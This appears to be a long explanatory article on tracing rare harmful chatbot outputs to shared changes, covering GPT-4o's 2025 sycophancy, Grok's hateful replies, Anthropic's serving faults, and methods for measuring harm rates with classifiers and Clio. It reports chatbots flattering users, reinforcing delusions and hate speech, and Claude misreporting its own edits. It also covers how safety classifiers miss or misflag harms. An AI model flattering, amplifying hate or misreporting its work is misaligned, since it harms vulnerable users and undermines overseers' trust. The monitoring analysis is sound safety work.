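# Tracing rare harmful chatbot outputs to one change shared by every deployed copy

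## How one change reaches every copy of a chatbot and harms only some conversations

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok is a language model that a company runs as many simultaneous instances, called deployed copies. All copies of one version hold the same learned numbers, and most work under the same standing instructions, so a single edit by the company, called a shared change, can reach every user within hours or days. A harmful change may still affect only a small share of conversations, and investigators then have to work back from scattered bad replies to the edit that made them more likely. In *Claude's Constitution*, its description of the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic treats the number of simultaneous conversations as a reason for caution because, at that scale, "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations".

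The most harmful cases come from OpenAI and xAI. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, as the company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In May 2025 an unauthorised edit to the instructions of Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law covered the episode in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In July 2025, after another change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, as Burke reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025).

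Three further cases did little or no serious harm, but the companies published unusually full accounts of how they traced them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to software faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar decline in Claude Code, a programming tool, in March and April 2026 to three product changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins often.

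### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which are stored in a file and determine how it responds to a given input. In April 2024, responding to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that this file never changes once a server has loaded it. He said that tens of thousands of identical servers were running the file (both remarks quoted in Willison, 2024).

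To change the weights, a company has to train the model further and replace the old file with a new one. This further training, called post-training, starts from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the base model on example answers. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores each response with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one candidate. If the candidate does well in evaluations, OpenAI gives it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups, and then releases it to everyone. The April 2025 release of GPT-4o took two days.

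A system prompt, the block of standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator places before every conversation, is much quicker to change because editing it requires no training. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. When GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI pushed new system-prompt text late on the Sunday. It began the rollback to the previous version only on the Monday, and that took about another day. A bad edit can take effect just as quickly. By xAI's account, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduced, someone modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. That same day, a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics, and the exchange became a published example of the fault.

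Serving software sits between the user and the model. It routes each request to a machine, stores text for reuse, fetches memories and search results, and picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from the options the model has scored. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations, and aims for the same quality on all of them. The faults of 2025 came in through this software, so identical weights don't guarantee identical answers, although in 2024 Clinton had seen no way for a model with a frozen file to drift.

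Code assembles a chatbot's system prompt, so a software update can change the prompt. In July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok brought back a set of outdated instructions, and the change stayed live for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An engineer who looked only for a deliberate rewrite of the prompt could have missed the cause.

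The context is all the text that goes into the model when it produces a reply. It includes the system prompt, which is the same for many users. The rest differs between conversations and includes the user's earlier messages, anything the software has stored about that user, and retrieved material such as the posts above a question on X. A company does not write this part, though its software controls how much of it reaches the model.

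### Why a shared change can do rare harm

A change to every copy can leave most conversations unaffected for three reasons: it may matter only in certain contexts, chance affects every reply, and sometimes only part of the traffic passes through the changed component.

One of the outdated Grok instructions told Grok to reflect a post's tone in its reply. This is presumably harmless when the post is friendly, but when the post is hateful, it amounts to an instruction to join in. xAI concluded that the outdated instructions had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Such a thread is a trigger context, meaning a context in which the shared change makes harmful output much more likely. Stored memories may play a similar role. OpenAI found that they made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

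The goblin habit was harmless, but it is the clearest measurement of this kind of concentration. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That works out to roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The software chooses each word partly by chance. According to Anthropic, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word and then draws one at random, usually after excluding the least likely words, those outside the top 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Two users who send identical text can therefore get different replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply sampled for that query shows a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sending the query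 many times and counting the replies that show the behaviour. Many queries had elicitation probabilities that were below 1% but not zero. A model that nearly always refused a request for dangerous instructions could still occasionally provide them, so a single good reply is weak evidence that a query is safe.

Some changes reach only part of the traffic. One of the 2025 Claude faults sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong group of servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. One of the 2026 Claude Code faults occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Companies also limit changes to some users on purpose, through A/B tests and through staged rollouts, which release a change to a growing share of users.

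### The arithmetic

A harm rate is the share of conversations, replies or users affected by the harmful output, and it can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, but Anthropic estimated that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message misrouted. Either figure alone would give a poor idea of the fault.

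With conversations as the unit, sort all conversations into kinds of context. Let s be the share of conversations that fall into a given kind, and p the chance of harm in a conversation of that kind. The overall harm rate H is then

H = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Each p is an average over the conversations in its group, and it reflects both random sampling and any chance that a conversation never reaches the changed component. A shared change affects the p's, while the s's depend mostly on users and events.

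To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose one trigger context makes up 0.2% of conversations, an update raises the chance of harm there from 0.5% to 5%, and this harm never occurs elsewhere.

| Kind of context | Share of conversations | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after | Contribution to H before | Contribution to H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger context | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
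| All others | 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | | | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the update raises the number of harmful ones from 1,000 a day to 10,000. That volume is realistic for a large service, since OpenAI has reported more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News. Even so, 9,999 of every 10,000 conversations after the update don't contain the harm. A test on 1,000 typical conversations would include about two from the trigger context and would most likely find no harm. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

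The example assumes no harm outside the trigger context, which makes the update's effect easier to detect. If every other context instead has a background rate of 1 in 10,000, the update raises the overall rate from about 1.1 to 2.0 in 10,000. The overall rate less than doubles, even though the rate in the trigger context rises tenfold.

A rare harm affects some people more often than others because they return more often to the context that triggers it. Someone in a long personal crisis, for example, may discuss it with a chatbot every evening. If each conversation in the trigger context carries an independent 5% chance of harm, a person who has one such conversation a day for 30 days has about a 79% chance of at least one harmful conversation. Before the update, that chance would have been 14%.

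### What it means to call the change the cause

In the example, the harm depends on both the model and the context. Neither version causes harm without the trigger context, and restoring the old version removes nine tenths of the harm. Because the update's effect depends on the context, the extra harm cannot be divided into a percentage from the weights and a percentage from the user's text.

Calling the update "the" cause means comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred if the company had kept the old version and the same users had had the same conversations. In the example, the old version would have produced 1,000 cases a day instead of 10,000, so the update accounts for an excess of 9,000 in the daily total. No one reading a single harmful transcript can tell whether it belongs to that excess or to the roughly 1,000 cases that the old version would have produced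 anyway.

The comparison has to hold the mix of contexts fixed, because that mix can also change. Suppose the company changes nothing, but a news event raises the trigger context from 0.2% of conversations to 2%. At the old 0.5% chance of harm, the overall rate again reaches 1 in 10,000. The daily count of harmful conversations is the same as after the bad update, but a rollback would not reduce it. To tell the two situations apart, the company has to measure the chance of harm within the trigger context.

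Singling out the change is also practical, because the company made it and can undo it. People with other concerns single out other conditions. On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk, xAI's owner, attributed Grok's behaviour to its being "too compliant to user prompts", which draws attention to what users had typed. xAI later blamed particular lines of its own instructions. Engadget reported both explanations, which are compatible, since the lines made Grok compliant and some of the posts it complied with were vile. Users could always write more such posts, but removing the lines changed how Grok answered all of them.

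One change may consist of several adjustments. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that adjustments that had each looked beneficial individually may have combined to make the model flattering. A release can therefore cause harm that none of its adjustments would have caused alone.

### How rare the harm was

Neither OpenAI nor xAI gave a harm rate in its account of the GPT-4o update or the Grok incidents, so the claim that harm was rare is partly an inference. For GPT-4o, that inference seems reasonable for serious harm but doubtful for mild harm. OpenAI called the model "noticeably more sycophantic", and flattery that people noticed so quickly was probably common. Replies that pushed someone towards a dangerous act were presumably much rarer, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and published no count afterwards. Its first statement, *Sycophancy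 in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users, so even a very low rate could have affected many people.

The two Grok incidents probably differed in how often Grok's output was harmful. In July, xAI wrote of behaviour that arose "in certain circumstances", which suggests the harm was confined to some threads, although Engadget noted Nazi references, some of them unprompted. In May, 404 Media reported that Grok would not stop talking about the subject for a few hours, so the rate of harmful output during that time may not have been low.

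Outside researchers can count only the posts that are still online when they collect their data. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations between Grok and users on X, reports a rate of toxic replies but treats it as a lower bound, because moderators may have already removed the worst ones. Burke reported in July 2025 that xAI was removing such replies.

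## Deciding whether scattered reports have a common cause

Investigators usually begin with a handful of complaints that may or may not share a cause. Before they look for the change responsible, they need to know whether the harmful output has become more common. This requires a definition of the output, a count, a total to divide the count by, and the same figures for an earlier period.

### Definition, denominator and baseline

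A good definition leads two people who read the same conversation to the same verdict. For some outputs, a formula is enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, and uses a standard readability score to determine which replies count.

Researchers use graded descriptions to identify the encouragement of a delusion, because no formula picks it out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded Claude conversations for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. The risk is mild if Claude lets a small factual slip pass and severe if it confirms a delusional belief about a government plot. A complaint about "sycophancy" could refer to either. Even the clinicians who rated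 mental-health responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The definition also determines the unit to count. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) warns that signs of harmful intent can emerge across several conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. Counting affected users might catch such a case, which counting bad conversations would miss. The denominator has to use the same unit and cover the same period as the count. A service that gains a third more users should expect about a third more complaints even if nothing has gone wrong.

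Finding a fair baseline is harder, because the users and their conversations change along with the product. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within high-risk topics, so a change in the mix of topics, such as users bringing Claude more personal problems, could not be the whole explanation. But a release on a single date would not by itself explain a rise that took several months, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any one cause.

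Where complaints cluster can be more informative than how many there are. A shared change starts at a particular time and often reaches only one version, feature or group of users. ChatGPT's goblin mentions, for example, clustered in its "Nerdy" personality. Suppose four of twelve complaints involve a feature that carries 5% of conversations. By chance, only 0.6 would be expected to involve it, and four or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. However, an analyst who tries 50 such groupings, such as by language or app version, has roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one cluster that strong. A cluster found this way is a hypothesis to test on the next batch of complaints.

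### False alarms in report counts

If complaints on a topic arrive independently at a steady average of λ a day, the number on any one day follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k complaints is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

If complaints about one topic average 4 a day, a day with 12 or more looks alarming, because chance alone produces one on only about 0.09% of days, or once in three years. But a company watches many topics. If it watches 200, each with the same average, it should expect 0.18 false alarms a day, or one every five or six days.

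A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes real problems slower to detect. The last column below shows what happens if a bad update doubles the average to 8.

| Complaints in a day | Share of days by chance (average 4) | False alarms across 200 topics | Share of days if the average doubles to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.1% | About 10 a day | 55% |
| 12 or more | 0.09% | One every five or six days | 11% |
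| 16 or more | 0.0005% | One every three years or so | 0.8% |

At the strictest threshold, a doubling of complaints would typically go unnoticed for months. A doubling is easier to detect in weekly totals, though this means waiting a week for each total. The usual total is 28, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 (the square root of the average), so a doubling to 56 is more than five standard deviations above the average.

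These figures are probably optimistic, because real complaints are not independent. One widely shared post can prompt dozens of complaints in an afternoon, so large spikes occur without any change to the chatbot more often than the Poisson formula implies. In 2025 Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing early complaints about Claude from normal variation.

### Who reports and who does not

Most harmful outputs probably go unreported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. That share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report material they were looking for.

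This problem is likely to be worse with flattery and delusion, because the person harmed may be pleased with the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Most users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it went on believing it. A company that counted thumbs-down ratings could see the count fall as this kind of harm increased.

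A report may also come long after the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, had confided in ChatGPT for months. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew how bad things were. A friend found the conversations on her laptop months after her death. NPR's account does not establish what part, if any, ChatGPT played in her death, but it shows how a serious case can be missing from a company's complaint counts while an investigator is examining them.

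Publicity distorts the counts in the other direction. After a news story, people remember old conversations and report them, and others paste in the same prompt to see whether it works. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. By October 2026 there were at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A lawsuit's filing date is also weak evidence of when a fault began.

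Some people provoke the bad output on purpose, for fun or as a test. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which had created more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT's teenage mode. The nonprofit found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide or self-harm often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the alerts were active. A test like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the testers chose the conversations. A provoked output can still be evidence of a change if the same provocation failed the week before.

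An investigator can reduce these distortions by counting each user once, recording the date of the conversation instead of the date of the complaint, and reading transcripts to separate outputs that users provoked from the rest, but these steps still miss people who never report.

### Measuring the rate in traffic

The alternative is to label a random sample of conversations, usually with a classifier, a second model that follows written instructions about what counts as a violation. Dobi and colleagues have run a system of this kind every day for over a year, and they estimate that it costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Because violations are rare, they oversample items that look risky and weight the results to compensate, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The same daily sample also gives separate rates by country, part of the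 site and age of content, which makes it easier to see where a rise is concentrated.

The weak point is the classifier's mistakes. Let θ be the true harm rate per conversation, r the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. The measured rate m is then

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, the true rate of harm is 0.01%. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve would be correct. If a bad update doubled the number of harmful conversations, the measured rate would rise by only about 8%.

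Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives the true harm rate of 0.01%, but only if the company knows f almost exactly. If it believed f was 0.09%, it would estimate 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If it believed f was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Dobi and colleagues therefore check any sudden rise before accepting it as real. They rerun the classifier on the same sample and send the flagged items that most affect the estimate to human experts.

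Having people check what the classifier flags is often easier. In the example, they would read about 1,090 conversations out of a million. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human review to correct the results of a model's search of 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. The corrected rate was lower than the raw rate for all four kinds of vulnerability.

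Classifiers can also miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of other models' failures in carrying out transactions, and the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct.

If r and f stay the same, comparing two periods cancels out most of the false flags, and the difference between the measured rates is (r − f) times the true difference. But an update that changes a model's tone might also change f, for example if the classifier tends to mistake warmth for flattery. The company would then measure a rise in harm that was caused by misclassification.

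The largest published measurement for a chatbot has some of these uncertainties. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded the clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger model graded the rest. Over 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard for a figure as small as 0.076%. A modest number of moderate conversations graded one level too high could make up much of the total. The small model also missed around 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Such errors can't easily explain the large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

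### When a sample contains no cases

If a sample of n independent conversations contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand clean conversations put the rate of harmful ones below 0.3%, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 harmful ones daily. A company needs 30,000 clean conversations to put the rate below 1 in 10,000. These bounds hold only if the reviewer would have recognised every harmful case. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n, where n is the number of conversations reviewed.

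Sampling within a suspected trigger context is far more efficient than sampling all traffic. Suppose the context makes up 0.2% of traffic. Finding 3,000 harmless conversations and no harmful ones in a sample from it would put the chance of harm there below 0.1%, so the context would add less than 1 in 500,000 to the overall rate. Reaching the same bound by sampling all traffic would take 1.5 million conversations.

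### Searching for patterns nobody has defined

A classifier counts only what someone has thought to describe. Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance, without staff reading users' conversations. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations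 cost about $49.

Anthropic relaxes some of these protections for safety investigations, so that a few authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. After releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it used Clio this way to look for harms that its tests had not anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because false positives concentrate in certain subjects, a measured harm rate can rise just because more people ask for help with CVs.

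Clio is suited to detecting harm that recurs in a recognisable form across many conversations. Its developers say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research teams each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises these teams against using the system's groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is. Claude tends to describe conversations in the worst light, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Claude will also name a problem in every conversation if asked to. Two runs on the same data also produce different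 groups. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories for counting, and the open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains.

The privacy protections are also in dispute. Outside experts Anthropic hired could not identify any user from the pilot's results, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from artificial conversations in a local copy of Clio. Their paper, *CLIOPATRA*, argues that only systems with formal guarantees, such as URANIA, protect users adequately.

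### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The figures in the last column are OpenAI's percentages applied to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
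| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

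OpenAI called these its best current estimates and said they might change materially as its methods improved. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI did not publish its classifier's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot apply the correction described above. The psychosis figure is 0.01% of messages, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000 would account for half of it.

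Later figures mostly reuse these. In August 2026 NPR estimated that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, by applying the old 0.15% to a newer total of 900 million users. OpenAI's May 2026 update reported improvements in tests but no new prevalence estimates. According to a company figure from October 2026, reported by Digital Trends, newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. Behaviour in real traffic may differ.

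The October 2025 percentages describe the state of users, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. They therefore indicate how common possible trigger contexts are, not how often ChatGPT responds badly in them. For bad responses in real traffic, OpenAI reported only that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the category, without giving the earlier rate.

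## Finding which change is responsible when several overlap: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A rise in bad outputs may have several causes at once. Anthropic faced this in August and September 2025, when three faults in the software that serves Claude overlapped, and again in March and April 2026, when three changes to Claude Code overlapped. These problems mainly affected quality, with Claude writing broken code, forgetting plans and inserting stray foreign characters. Engineers tracing a dangerous output would have to separate its causes in much the same way.

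### Matching dates and slices of traffic

An engineer usually starts by checking the change log, the company's record of what it released and when, for changes that went live shortly before the complaints began. Dates alone seldom identify the cause, because a large service changes often, complaints can lag, and unrelated faults can overlap. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a faulty change to Claude Code that affected two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a network problem that produced errors in the same two models on 26 and 27 March. Someone who relied only on dates could have blamed the network, seen it recover, and stopped investigating two weeks before Anthropic fixed the other fault.

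Engineers next work out which requests each change could have reached and compare those with where the complaints come from. They split the cases by model, platform, product version, and session length or age. A change that reached only one model cannot explain complaints about another.

A slice that the change did not reach is also a useful comparison. Suppose complaints rise from 2 to 6 per 100,000 requests where a change is live, and from 2 to 3 where it is not. News coverage and other influences common to both slices presumably account for a rise of 1, and the change for the remaining 3. This estimate is wrong if something else changed in only one slice, which is likely when releases overlap.

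Some faults affect an obvious subset of requests. Anthropic's *Incident History* records one in April 2026 that lowered the quality only of "structured outputs", replies that the software forces into a format the customer specifies. It lasted just under ten hours.

Splitting the data by model can mislead, because the model a user selects may not do all the work. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, users point out that Claude Code sends some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that only the detailed logs show this.

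### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Complaints about Claude's coding grew through August 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* quotes a user who said Claude had ignored its plan and spoiled the code, and others who said it misreported its edits. Some users suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or running a compressed, less reliable version. Others blamed the complainers, suggesting that their conversations had grown too long or their codebases too large. Scepticism was reasonable at the time because, as Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

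On 5 August, routing software began misdirecting some ordinary short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version with a much larger context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Those servers answered the short requests less well, for reasons Anthropic did not explain. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, sent many more short requests to them. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests rose from an initial 0.8% to a peak of 16% on 31 August.

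Matching complaints to changes by date would have worked badly here, because complaints jumped on 29 August, when a change only amplified a fault that was already 24 days old. Undoing that change would presumably have brought the share back to around 0.8% and left the fault in place. Anthropic's engineers did not at first connect the jump with such a standard change. They began releasing corrected routing software on 4 September.

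The corrupted tokens came from a configuration error on 25 August, which affected servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. A fault like this is comparatively easy to recognise because Thai words almost never turn up in an English answer by chance, so a few such reports are better evidence than many complaints that Claude seems less clever.

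The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip, and this one had a hidden bug in an operation called approximate top-k. Before Claude's software draws the next token at random, it finds the most probable candidates. An exact search used to be slow because the model is spread over tens of chips or more, so Anthropic used approximate top-k, which was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and certain models, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

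A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the bug in approximate top-k. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes lost the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting that should always select that token. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the software could rank different tokens as most likely. Engineers added the workaround to deal with this. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and, believing they no longer needed the workaround, removed it, which exposed the top-k bug.

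The same prompt could now work on one request and fail on the next. Switching on debugging tools could also change the result, so engineers could not rely on their usual way of examining a fault. They first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 then fitted the same pattern, and the engineers rolled back the code there on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model too. A short test program helped pin down the cause, because it gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. Anthropic replaced the approximation with an exact search, which by then took little extra time.

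The table shows which slices each fault reached. Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI are outside platforms that also sell access to Claude.

| Fault | Models | Platforms | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own; Bedrock (at most 0.18% of requests); Vertex AI (under 0.0004%) | From 5 August; fix released from 4 September |
| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | 25 to 28 August (Opus); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) |
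| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks from 4 September |

Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform was the worst place to look for a cause, since all three faults may have been present there in late August. Other combinations of model and platform had only one. Only the compiler fault could explain a decline in Haiku 3.5, only the corrupted tokens one in Opus 4.1, and only misrouting one in Sonnet 4 on Bedrock. This is easy to see in the finished table, but Anthropic's engineers had to fill it in while the faults were live, and most of the complaints they received came from wherever most users were.

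Anthropic expanded its public explanation in stages. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice of 29 August in which Anthropic attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August to a software rollout. The dates and symptoms match the corrupted tokens, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced two more faults on 9 September, the misrouting and evidently the compiler fault. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and published the full account on 17 September.

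Each announcement was accurate but incomplete, and a reader who saw only the first would have missed most of the problem. Even the full account doesn't explain the complaints about Opus 4.1 that Anthropic was still investigating in September, because Anthropic identified no fault in that model after 28 August. The complaints may have been late reports of the August fault, or they may have had another cause.

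### From the share of requests to the share of users

Each user sends many requests, so the share of users affected can be far larger than 0.8%. If the software routes every request independently and sends a share q to the wrong servers, the chance that a user with n requests has at least one misrouted is

U = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.008 and n = 50, this gives 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33%.

However, Claude's requests were not routed independently. Anthropic calls the routing "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. In the extreme case, the software makes only one routing choice per session, so the exponent is the number of sessions instead of the number of requests. The table compares three ways of grouping a user's 50 requests.

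| Grouping of 50 requests | Users with at least one misrouted | Average misrouted per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Each routed separately | 33% | 1.2 |
| 5 sessions of 10 | 3.9% | 10 |
| 1 session of 50 | 0.8% | 50 |

In every row, 1,000 users have 400 misrouted requests in total. With sticky routing, most users have none, and the rest get poor answers for whole sessions.

Anthropic's estimate that the misrouting reached about 30% of Claude Code users fits sticky routing better than independent routing. Claude Code sends a separate request for each step of a task, so a regular user can send 500 in a month. If the software had routed each request independently, 98% of such users would have had at least one misrouted, even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%. The comparison is only suggestive, because a large number of light users would also lower the share affected. No one can calculate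 the number of separate routing choices per user from the 30% figure, because the misrouting rate varied too much. Reaching 30% would take about 44 choices at a rate of 0.8%, but only two at 16%.

When errors are concentrated this way, users' reports conflict. One developer gets bad responses all afternoon while a colleague doing similar work with the same model notices nothing, and each has good reason to doubt the other. A user who gave up and started a new conversation would often have reached an unaffected server and seen Claude improve, which would have seemed to support the theory that long conversations were to blame.

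Routing each session only once also weakens tests. If an engineer checks 1,000 independently routed requests at a fault rate of 0.8%, the chance of missing the fault is about 0.03%. If the 1,000 requests come from 20 sessions of 50, each routed only once, the engineer has in effect made 20 checks, and the chance of missing the fault is 85%.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

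In the 2026 case, the fault was in the software and instructions that Claude Code wraps around the model, not in the weights or the servers. Anthropic found that the same changes had also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who used the models directly through its programming interface (API).

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models | Sessions affected |
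|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those once idle for over an hour |
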